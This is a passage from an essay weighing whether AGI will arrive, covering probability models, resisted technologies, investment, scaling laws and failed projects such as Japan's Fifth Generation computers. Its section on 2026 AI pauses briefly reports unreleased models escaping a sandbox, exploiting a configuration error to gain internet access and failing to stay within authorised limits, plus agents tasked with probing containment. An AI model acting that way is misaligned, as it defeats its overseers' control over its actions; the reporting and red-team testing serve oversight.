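With a shrinking chance, nearly all the hope lies in the first century. All the years after that add only about one percentage point.

As long as no single year makes success certain, eventual success is certain only if the yearly chances add up to infinity. Even then, it may take too long to matter in practice. Suppose the chance is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. These chances add up to infinity, so success is guaranteed, but reaching a 50% chance would take about 10³⁰ years, compared with the universe's current age of about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years.

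These numbers are illustrations, not estimates for AGI. The real yearly chance could rise as computers get cheaper, more researchers join the field, neuroscientists learn how brains work, or AI systems take over more of the research. Bostrom's argument that neglected projects get easier is in effect a reason to expect a rise. But the chance could also fall if researchers have already tried the most promising ideas, investors lose patience, or governments restrict the work. If Deutsch is right that one brilliant idea is missing, the chance might stay roughly flat for a long time, because nobody can plan when to have it. A forecaster may also lower her estimate after many failed attempts, since they are evidence that the task is harder than she thought.

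The table assumes that AGI is within reach and that research never ends. Someone who puts a 10% probability on AGI being too hard for people ever to develop cannot consistently give more than a 90% probability that it will ever arrive, however much time people have. The possibility that research stops matters too. Suppose that each year brings a 1% chance of success and, if success does not come, a 1% chance that research ends for good. The probability that AGI ever arrives is then

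0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.50

If the yearly chance that research ends is only 0.1%, the chance that AGI is eventually built rises to about 91%. Bostrom's condition that development efforts do not effectively cease can therefore greatly affect the result.

### From "some day" to "now"

Even a sound argument that AGI will arrive eventually would not be a reason to build it soon. Borretti (2026) argues in *On Inevitability* that people often treat it as one. He is writing about artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities, but the point applies equally to AGI. He notes that "inevitable" covers the whole future of humanity, a period so long that almost anything will happen in it. Someone may reasonably believe that humans will not be the dominant intelligence in a million years, but it does not follow that companies should build humanity's replacement today. Borretti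 compares this to reasoning that, since everyone dies some day, one might as well die now.

Borretti suggests replacing "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. Someone who calls AGI 5-inevitable has to defend the claim that nothing could prevent it within five years. Borretti thinks such claims are false because so few people can advance the most capable AI systems. By his count, only two companies are at the forefront, both in the same city. They spend hundreds of billions of dollars to make modest advances, and the same small group of researchers moves from one leading company to another. Only the United States and China are in the race.

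Probably more than two companies build the most advanced models, since Google does too. But even if there are four or five, a government that wanted to stop them would know where to find them. This is a good reason to doubt that AGI is inevitable in the next few years, but a weaker one over a century, because computing may become cheap enough for many more organisations to build such models.

Borretti also responds to the argument that competition leaves nobody any choice. He argues that if the United States can understand that superintelligence would be a catastrophe, so can China, and that both have an interest in preventing it. But a government that thinks the risk is small, or doesn't trust the other to hold back, still has a reason to race.

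Some people say that AGI is too valuable for anyone to give up. He replies that societies have given up valuable technologies before, and cites nuclear power, which he calls "effectively illegal everywhere". This is an exaggeration, since France and many other countries use nuclear power, but there are better-documented examples of restraint.

### Have people turned down valuable technologies?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has collected cases in which people had strong incentives to pursue a technology but did not. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* focuses on cases where someone might have expected to gain a lot but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them, such as risks to other people.

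Some people argue that valuable technologies always arrive. A technology that people turned down is strong evidence against this only if it was feasible, somebody with the means to build it wanted it, and people turned it down everywhere. Few cases meet all three conditions.

#### Human reproductive cloning

Human reproductive cloning would create a baby with almost the same genes as an existing person. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists it among technologies that people have slowed down over safety or ethics. She points out that countries have barely pursued human cloning and genetic modification, even without an explicit agreement to hold back. AI Impacts' list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, does not name cloning and includes "genetic engineering of humans" only as a plausible case that nobody there has investigated.

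It is unclear whether cloning people is feasible. *The Scope and Nature of the Inquiry*, a chapter on the ethics of cloning, describes a 2020 study in which scientists produced healthy cloned macaque monkeys with no signs of abnormal development. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*, which argues against human cloning, emphasises the miscarriages, placental defects and later medical problems of cloned animals. Both can be right, because a method that sometimes produces healthy monkeys might still fail too often for doctors to use it on people.

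Demand for human cloning is uncertain too. *The Reproductive Technology Advances No One Asked For*, an article in The Scientist by a physician and a bioethicist, argues that reproductive research needs to offer specific benefits for health or infertility, and questions whether cloning does. Human cloning may therefore be absent because people think it is wrong, because it is still dangerous, or because few people want it. Until someone can separate these explanations, its absence is weak evidence that people can permanently resist a technology that works and that many of them want.

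#### Cooling the planet with aerosols

Geoengineering is a more persuasive case. The best-known proposal is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger, estimates that this would have direct costs of $1 billion to $10 billion a year and, by mid-century, bring global benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year. No country had attempted it at the time of the study, in March 2023.

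Before 2006 there was a taboo against publishing on geoengineering, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 a year. Researchers tried to run two outdoor experiments between 2010 and 2023, but neither took place. Heninger attributes this to opposition from most climate scientists, which made funding scarce, and to environmental groups that campaigned against individual experiments.

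A single country's incentive was smaller than the trillions in total benefits, because most of those benefits would go to other countries. Heninger estimates the net gain to a single large country at about $10 billion a year. For a coastal city, building dikes would cost about as much as geoengineering or less. No one knows exactly how well the method would work, because opposition has prevented the experiments that would measure its effects and risks. This kind of restraint can keep people from ever learning that a technology is feasible. But the case is only a few decades old, and the incentive will grow if climate damage gets worse.

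#### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is clearly feasible, and many governments have wanted it. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa (2023) reports that Italy banned it and that safety regulation in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Until around 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost of new capacity by a roughly constant fraction. When countries built fewer plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaper, and the high costs discouraged further construction.

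But other countries kept building nuclear plants, so restrictions in some places changed how much nuclear power the world has, not whether it exists. The question for AGI is whether it will arrive at all, and it would still arrive if every country but one banned it and the last one built it.

#### Would the same restraint work for AGI?

Heninger concludes from cases like these that human-level AI could be feasible and still not be built. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, he describes them as long-term pauses that people achieved through existing institutions, without a world government or total surveillance. They are a fair answer to the claim that economic incentives always overcome opposition quickly. Grace adds that progress can be slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn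 it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

The biggest weakness of the evidence, as Korzekwa acknowledges, is that it is often unclear who could have profited from these technologies. Much of the value of a cooler planet or cleaner air goes to the public. Companies can sell AI directly, so he expects them to capture its value more easily. AI may also be harder to police, because a data centre training an advanced AI may look just like one updating a search engine, whereas anyone can recognise a nuclear power plant under construction. The temptation to build AGI is therefore probably harder to resist than the temptation to build any of these three.

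### The AI pauses of 2026

In 2026 AI companies began to hold back some of their own work. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI capabilities might soon advance faster than people can understand or control them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development, so that society could choose to slow down. They did not demand an immediate halt. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

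The following month, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Heath (2026) reported the decision on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its largest planned training run restarted on 28 August.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace of development.

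Later that month an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company suspended training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October. By then the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had reported further weaknesses in its internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

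In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay of its own, postponing the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Amodei said no security incident prompted the decision. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, with safeguards required at each successive threshold.

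According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the pause, which will make up for part of the delay. Amodei said the company would extend the pause if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January. Anthropic had also raised $81.3 billion by going public on 19 November, so it has the money to continue and shareholders who expect a return.

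There was also strong pressure against slowing down. OpenAI said that its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China dismissed the American companies' proposal as a "Cold War tactic". The Associated Press reported in September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Cheng (2026) found in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for faster progress despite the rare agreement among the companies. Amodei thinks that voluntary restraint is not enough and that only legislation can make every company comply.

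These events show that some restraint is possible despite competition. But the pauses lasted days or weeks, and the companies always intended to resume. As of early December 2026, none of them had given up on building more capable systems.

### Delay and abandonment

A temporary delay matters less over longer periods. Suppose each year of work has a 1% chance of achieving AGI, and everyone stops for ten years and then resumes. The pause cuts the probability of AGI within 20 years from 18% to just under 10%, but within a century only from 63% to about 60%. It does not change the probability that AGI ever arrives.

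Still, Grace criticises people who treat a temporary delay as if it were no delay. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people worldwide every year. The ban eventually ended, but it lasted long enough to matter to millions of people. Similarly, a 30-year delay to AGI would matter greatly to anyone alive today, even if it left the eventual outcome unchanged.

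A pause can also change the yearly chance of AGI being built after the pause ends. If experienced teams break up and investors leave, the chance may be lower than before, much as engineers learned less about building cheap reactors once construction slowed. If chips keep improving during the pause, the chance may be higher.

To prevent AGI permanently, everyone capable of building it would have to hold back for as long as it remained feasible. A worldwide ban with a constant 2% chance of collapsing each year would have only about a 13% chance of surviving for a century, and would almost certainly fail eventually. But a ban can become more stable as it ages. If the yearly chance of collapse started at 2% and shrank by 3% of its value each year, the ban would have roughly an even chance of lasting forever.

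The history of other technologies suggests that opposition can last for decades but can also fade quickly. Opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima accident of 2011, and opponents of trials that deliberately infect volunteers still cite the Tuskegee syphilis study, which ended in 1972. However, the taboo on publishing about geoengineering collapsed within a few years after one eminent scientist broke it.

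## Does heavy investment make success likely?

AI companies and their suppliers are spending on AI at a rate that few technologies have ever attracted. People who are confident about AGI often cite this spending, and it could support their confidence in two ways. The money might make AGI more likely by paying for progress. It might also be evidence that AGI was already likely, because investors with a lot at stake have looked into the question and decided to bet on it.

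The difference is like that between paying to train a racehorse and betting on it. Training can make the horse run faster, whereas a rush of large bets doesn't affect its speed but may suggest that somebody knows something about it.

### The size of the bet

Most of the money goes on capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up this spending for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which account for most spending on AI infrastructure.

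| Year | Capital expenditure of the five companies | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

Some of this spending is not for AI, since the companies also build warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. The spending is worldwide, so the comparison with US GDP is approximate. The 2026 forecast now looks slightly low. By the end of October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, without counting Oracle (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

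Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia University, estimated in a paper for a September 2026 Brookings Institution conference that the AI build-out would cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6% of US GDP a year (Mint, *The AI build-out is becoming the biggest economic bet in US history*). Railways took 2.2% a year between 1870 and 1890, and highways 1.1% between 1956 and 1973 (The Irish Times, *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?*, 2026).

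The companies can no longer pay for all this out of their earnings. According to Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, reported by The Irish Times, the same five companies spent 38% of the cash from their operations on capital projects in 2020 and 69% in 2025. The forecast for 2026 is 113%, so they have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more on capital projects in the third quarter than its operations brought in, and its shares fell by more than 10% in after-hours trading, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. Meta (2026) reported that its revenue grew by 26% in the same quarter but its costs grew by 68%, which cut its operating margin from 40% to 20%.

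Revenue at the companies that develop the most advanced models is growing fast from a low base. Anthropic took in $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17 billion in the third quarter.

The prospectus also shows a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but this is mostly an accounting effect. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and their value rose along with the company's. Its operating loss was only $693 million. The future cost of computing is a greater risk. Anthropic has committed to nearly $900 billion of infrastructure purchases and leases over many years, according to Observer.

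Investors became more nervous during the autumn. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* describes a global sell-off in AI shares, as investors doubted that the spending would bring quick returns and borrowing became more expensive. OpenAI reportedly cut the valuation it was seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) notes that US share indexes were at seven-month lows when Anthropic went public on 19 November. Its shares still rose from $83 to $97.17 that day. This valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

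### What extra computing power buys

In most fields, nobody can say in advance how much progress another billion dollars will buy. Language models are a partial exception. Engineers train them to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text, and measure their errors with a number called the loss. The loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the word that comes next. A scaling law is a measured relationship between the loss and the computing power, data and model size used in training.

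Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss L falls with the amount of computing power C, or compute, roughly as

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.054

where C₀ is a constant. Because this is a power law, multiplying compute by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. For example, doubling compute cuts it by about 3.7%. To cut the loss by 10%, engineers need to multiply compute by

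(1 / 0.9)^(1/0.054) ≈ 7

Each further 10% cut takes seven times as much compute. If the first model cost $100 million to train and the price of compute stayed the same, three successive cuts would raise the training cost to about $700 million, then $5 billion, then $35 billion. Cheaper chips and better training methods can lower these sums, but each step still costs far more than the one before.

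This simple formula also implies that enough compute could bring the loss as close to zero as anyone likes. That cannot be right, because no model could always guess how a stranger will finish the sentence "My favourite colour is". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore gives the law with a floor:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, A is a constant, and the exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out L∞ can easily make the measured exponent less than half its true size.

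The table compares the two formulas. The column with a floor uses double the exponent, 0.108, and a floor of half the starting loss, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Reduction in loss | Compute needed without a floor | Compute needed with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 times as much | 8 times as much |
| 19% | 50 times | 84 times |
| 27% | 350 times | 1,400 times |
| 50% | 375,000 times | No amount is enough |

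The two formulas give almost the same price for the next small improvement, but they diverge further out, where nobody has measurements. Kaplan and colleagues similarly found that their equations for compute and for data contradicted each other far beyond the models they had studied, so they expected their predictions to fail before that point. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly treats a scaling law as a description of a particular range, not as a universal theorem.

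#### From lower loss to general intelligence

Investors want systems that can do valuable work, and no formula converts a lower prediction loss into a measure of that ability. Suppose a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of 5%. A 10% cut in the loss raises this to about 6.7%. Nobody could work out from that increase alone whether the model can now do a company's accounts.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports experiments that trained networks on random walks, which are sequences produced by hopping at random between connected points. The loss followed a power law almost as closely as it does for human language, and sometimes more closely. A random walk contains very little to understand, so a smooth scaling curve does not by itself show that a system is moving towards general intelligence.

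Still, extra compute has clearly improved more than next-word prediction. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) credits it with much of the progress in AI so far. It adds that keeping up the recent pace would take exponentially more capital, though it does not expect a shortage of finance to be the immediate obstacle.

### When the missing ingredient is an idea

Research in other fields also tends to get more expensive. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb treated progress as the product of two quantities:

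growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but by 2014 maintaining that pace took roughly 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

Chips kept improving because companies kept hiring more researchers, so investment produced progress, but at a rising cost. AGI research could follow the same pattern. Suppose researchers have a 1% chance of achieving AGI in the first year, and each year's chance is proportional to how much they discover. If their number stays fixed while their productivity falls by about 5% a year, the chance that they ever succeed is only about 18%. Keeping the yearly chance at 1% would require enough investment to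 double their number about every 13 years.

AI might break this pattern by doing the research itself. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" by using AI to build better AI. Companies could then buy more research by buying more chips. But this works only to the extent that AI systems can already replace human researchers, so we cannot simply assume it when arguing that AGI will arrive.

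Money helps most when researchers know what to do and need to do more of it, and least when nobody has had the right idea. In Milmo's *‘We could hit a wall’*, David Bader, a computer scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, worries that AGI may need a fundamentally different approach. If it does, he says, companies are trying to reach the moon by building taller ladders. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, also sees a clear possibility that progress will stall, but thinks it more likely to continue.

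People who agree on every fact about the spending can still disagree about how much it helps, because they disagree about whether today's methods only need more scale. Suppose, using invented numbers, that if scale is enough, heavy spending raises the chance of AGI by 2040 from 20% to 80%. If a new idea is missing, spending raises the chance only from 10% to 15%, since companies can hire more people to look for the idea but cannot schedule its discovery. Someone who thinks the two situations are equally likely should conclude that the spending raises the overall chance from 15% to about 48%. For someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that scale is enough, the increase is from 11% to about 22%.

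If AGI depends on an idea that researchers haven't found yet, heavy spending can delay the discovery of that idea by drawing talented people into the wrong approach. But large computers also let researchers test new ideas quickly, including ideas unrelated to today's language models.

### What investors' money reveals

Spending could also be evidence that AGI is likely, even if it did nothing to bring AGI closer. The strength of this evidence depends on how well investors can tell good ventures from bad ones.

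Suppose that 20% of ambitious technological ventures would succeed, and that investors fund 80% of those and 40% of the ones that would fail. Out of 100 ventures, investors fund 16 of the 20 that would succeed and 32 of the 80 that would fail. So 16 of the 48 funded ventures succeed, or 33%. Learning that investors have funded a venture should therefore raise our estimate of its chance of success from 20% to 33%.

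The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here it is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, so a venture that would succeed is twice as likely to be funded as one that would fail. The table varies only the share of failing ventures that investors fund.

| Share of ventures that would fail but get funding | Likelihood ratio | Chance of success given funding |
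|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 67% |
| 40% | 2 | 33% |
| 70% | 1.14 | 22% |
| 80% | 1 | 20% |

In the last row, investors fund good and bad ventures equally often, so even a large investment is no evidence that a venture is good. Nobody has measured these percentages for something like AGI. But large companies do sometimes spend heavily on ventures that disappoint, as Meta did when it lost tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality.

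#### Copying and shared information

Several investors provide more evidence than one only if their judgments are at least partly independent. If five investors each provided an independent signal with a likelihood ratio of 2, the combined ratio would be 2⁵ = 32, and the chance of success would rise from 20% to 89%. If four of them copied the first, the chance would rise only to 33%, the same as with one investor.

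Investors in AI are far from independent of one another. They read the same test results, talk to the same people and watch one another closely. Some also fund their own customers. For instance, Milmo describes a deal in which Nvidia invests in OpenAI and OpenAI buys Nvidia's chips, so the two companies' spending is not two independent signs of confidence.

A forecaster who treats investment as evidence also risks counting the same evidence twice. If investors are optimistic because AI systems have improved quickly, and she has already taken that improvement into account, she learns little more from their optimism. She learns more from their investment only to the extent that they know something she does not, such as the results of unpublished experiments. AI companies have such results, but they also have strong reasons to sound confident when they raise money.

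#### Betting on an outcome one thinks unlikely

It can make sense to invest in a venture that will probably fail. A project that costs $1 trillion and would return $50 trillion breaks even on average if its chance of success is 2%. Funding it shows at most that the investor thinks the chance is above 2%. The larger the payoff people associate with AGI, the less their spending reveals about how likely they think it is.

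Fear of missing out makes companies willing to invest at even lower odds of success. A company with a profitable search engine may spend heavily on AI because it would be ruined if a rival built AGI first. The spending is like home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. Anthropic made a similar point in its prospectus, which Mowshowitz reads as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to close the loop.

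Many investors could also make money without AGI. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, told Milmo that most of what companies are doing is about changing advertising, search, software and social networks. He pointed out that oil and gas extraction costs about $600 billion a year, so the sums going into AI are large but not impossible. Google's cloud business, where customers were paying for AI that already exists, gives his view some support. Its revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and IBTimes UK reports that its operating profit more than tripled.

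Anyone who treats investment as evidence that AGI will arrive also has to treat a pullback by investors as evidence that it won't. The autumn sell-off and the earlier rise in share prices are both weak evidence, because share prices depend on interest rates, debt and news about individual companies as well as on the prospects of the technology.

### Is the market pricing in AGI?

Investors' beliefs are hard to observe, so people try to infer them from spending and prices. Milmo reports that David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, argued in October 2025 that only AGI could justify the sums companies plan to invest over the next ten years. The writer Yarrow Bouchard argues that market prices do not reflect an expectation of AGI.

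Cahn and Bouchard could both be right, because Cahn's claim is about what would have to happen for the planned spending to pay off, while Bouchard's is about what investors expect. If both are right, companies are planning investments that would pay off only in a future most investors don't expect, and some of those plans will probably never get funding.

According to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*, Van Nieuwerburgh calculated in his paper that the investments require the AI industry to earn about $3.7 trillion in annual revenue by 2032. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn around $100 billion, and would have to grow by roughly 80% a year to reach that figure. That revenue would equal about a tenth of the US economy in 2032, if GDP grew by 3% a year. Earning that much would take far more than better chatbots and search engines, though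 it would not strictly require AGI.

Share prices give Bouchard some support. At the end of its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about a third as much as Apple. If investors were confident that Anthropic would soon own a system able to do essentially all cognitive work, they would presumably value it above Apple, which mainly sells phones. But they might expect competition to drive down the profits from AGI, or a government to take control of it, so the lower valuation does not prove that they doubt the technology.

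The same price can also reflect either a small chance of an enormous payoff or a good chance of a moderate one. Ignoring the delay before any payoff, an investor could value Anthropic at $1.75 trillion because she is sure it will be worth exactly that, or because she gives it a 10% chance of being worth $15 trillion and a 90% chance of being worth $280 billion. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, notes that share prices have run far ahead of prices in the debt market. One possible explanation is that shareholders collect the enormous payoff if it comes, while lenders get back only their loan with interest and so care much more about the likelier, smaller outcome.

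#### Inferring beliefs from spending

Wachter and Wachter used the spending to estimate what companies expect. In their model, the amount of capital worth owning grows in proportion to productivity, so companies planning to expand as quickly as these five must expect a large jump in productivity. They estimate the expected jump at a factor of about 2.7 for the AI sector, which would add about five percentage points to US economic growth by 2030.

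This is far more than the economist Daron Acemoglu expected in 2024, when he estimated that AI would raise economy-wide productivity by only about 0.7% over ten years. But it is far less than most people would expect from AGI. Wachter and Wachter also consider further jumps that would transform the economy. They assumed a 50% chance of such a jump in each of two years to reflect maximum uncertainty, so that number is not a finding about what companies believe. From share prices, they derived a chance of about 4% a year after 2030.

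The method assumes that companies maximise their value and judge their prospects sensibly. It therefore does little to address the suspicion that they are copying one another. If they were all too optimistic, the model would still forecast high productivity.

#### What interest rates imply

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed looking at interest rates instead. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, they start from a standard formula:

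r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption, ρ measures people's impatience, and γ measures how strongly they prefer to spread consumption evenly over time. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more interest. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% would raise the real interest rate from 3% to 11%.

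"AGI and the EMH", an essay from January 2023, argues that long-term real interest rates should rise whether people expect AI to bring explosive growth or extinction. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within 20 years, for example, has little reason to save for retirement. Because rates were low, the essay concluded that markets were not expecting either outcome within 30 years.

Low rates are a good argument against the claim that investors as a whole are *certain* that such AI is coming soon, but a weaker one against the claim that they think it quite possible. In Wachter and Wachter's model, expected long-term growth rises to about 7% a year, but the interest rate on safe investments rises by only about half a percentage point. Because the future in the model is so uncertain, people want safe savings in case the boom never comes, which holds the rate down. The extra return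 that investors demand for holding shares rises by more, about three percentage points.

Rising interest rates would also be ambiguous evidence of whether investors expect AGI. Bond yields rose in the autumn of 2026, but a surge of borrowing to build data centres or fear of inflation can raise them whether or not anyone expects AGI.

### Bubbles in technologies that work

Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, of the University of Maryland, studied why some new technologies lead to financial bubbles and others do not. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), they compared dozens of major technologies from the past 150 years. They included many that never had a bubble, because a list of famous crashes cannot show what sets those cases apart. They found four factors that make a bubble more likely:

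- **Uncertainty.** Nobody knows how useful the technology will be or which companies will profit from it.
- **Pure plays.** Investors can buy shares in companies whose fortunes depend on that one technology.
- **Novice investors.** Many inexperienced people are able to put money in.
- **A good story.** The technology fits a simple and exciting account of how it will change the world.

Goldfarb scored AI eight out of eight on these criteria in a 2025 interview with Brian Merchant for *Wired*. Anthropic's flotation has since strengthened the case for that score by giving ordinary investors what Gulf News calls their first chance to bet directly on a stand-alone AI giant. But the scoring involves judgement, and someone who already believes in a bubble can easily give high marks.

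A bubble means that prices have risen too far, not that the technology will fail. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* lists American canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s and the internet in the 1990s as technologies that transformed the economy but also attracted too much investment, after which the market fell.

Investors can lose money on a technology even if it works, because competition can pass the benefits to customers. Suppose an investor pays $100 for a railway share and expects it to earn $10 a year. The railway runs well, but a rival builds a parallel line, fares fall and the share earns only $3 a year. If investors still want a return of 10%, the share is now worth $30, and she has lost 70% of her money. Companies that develop AI could face the same problem if several of them build equally good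 systems and compete on price.

A crash could still affect whether and when AGI arrives. Companies that can no longer borrow would build fewer data centres, and progress that depends on multiplying compute would slow. The effect might not be permanent, because the equipment would remain after the crash. Much of the internet infrastructure that ruined its investors around 2000 later proved valuable, as Observer points out. But AI chips may be less useful to later buyers, because they go out of date within years, while a railway line can last for decades.

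## When has heavy spending failed, and when has it worked?

Governments and companies spent heavily on new technologies long before AI. Some projects failed completely, some succeeded ahead of schedule, and a few that looked like failures succeeded late. None of the projects below attempted anything that physics forbids, so those that failed must have failed at a later step between possibility and arrival. In some cases nobody found a method. In others the method worked in a test but never in a usable machine, or the machine worked but too few people would pay for it.

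A technology can fail because nobody can make it work as promised (capability risk) or because it works but too few people want it at its price (demand risk). Anyone who compares AGI with Concorde or virtual reality should say which risk they mean, because a machine that works but doesn't sell is no evidence that another machine can't be built.

### Projects without a method

#### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

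In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a project to build a new kind of computer for AI. Its official goal was new technology for "knowledge-based information processing", according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. Watkins, in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, describes a more ambitious goal, a computer that would work out what its user wanted and then do it.

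The researchers started from logic programming, particularly the language Prolog. A programmer gives the computer facts and rules, and the computer searches for answers that follow from them. Given that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Carla's father, and a rule defining a grandmother, it can work out that Anna is Carla's grandmother. When one line of search fails, the program backtracks to an earlier choice and tries another. This worked well on small, tidy problems, but nobody had shown that searching through more rules faster would produce a computer that understood people.

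Japan's Fifth Generation project cost about ¥54 billion over 11 years, which Ishikawa (1993) gives as $417 million in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. Its engineers built five models of a parallel computer, one of them with 512 processors. The hardware worked, but a June 1992 *New York Times* article, which Watkins reproduces, reported that the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The government offered the software free to anyone.

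Computer scientists still disagree about what went wrong. Prolog searches by backtracking, which fits badly with many processors working at once. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) describes how the project changed languages when it tried to combine the two. The new language, KL1, lacked Prolog's ability to search. Its name included the word "kernel", which suggests that its designers hoped to add search back, but KL1 stayed basically the same until the project ended.

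*Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation* argues that no amount of cleverness could have solved this problem. A program that interacts with the world has to commit to its choices because it can't undo its actions. A cash machine, for example, can't backtrack after handing over money. Each commitment also rules out options that might have led to the answer. This is a good argument against basing all computing on pure logic programming, but it doesn't show that such programs could never be intelligent, because a system could search through its options internally before acting.

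*Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) emphasises that Japanese companies refused to turn the project's hardware into products. The *New York Times* article similarly reported that the industry had moved in another direction. These explanations are compatible, but the missing method probably matters more. Companies had little use for an unusual computer that ran logic programs quickly, but they would surely have wanted one that understood its users.

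*Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* argues that the project succeeded in several ways. It produced research on parallel databases and automated theorem proving and trained a generation of Japanese computer scientists. These benefits were real, but almost any project that employs good researchers for a decade will produce some. They don't count as arrival, because a technology arrives only when it does what its backers promised.

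#### The Human Brain Project

The European Union launched the Human Brain Project in 2013 to understand the human brain by modelling it in a computer. The project's founder, Henry Markram, said it could simulate the brain down to its cells within a decade. That would have been a large step towards brain emulation, one of the routes to AI that Chalmers listed.

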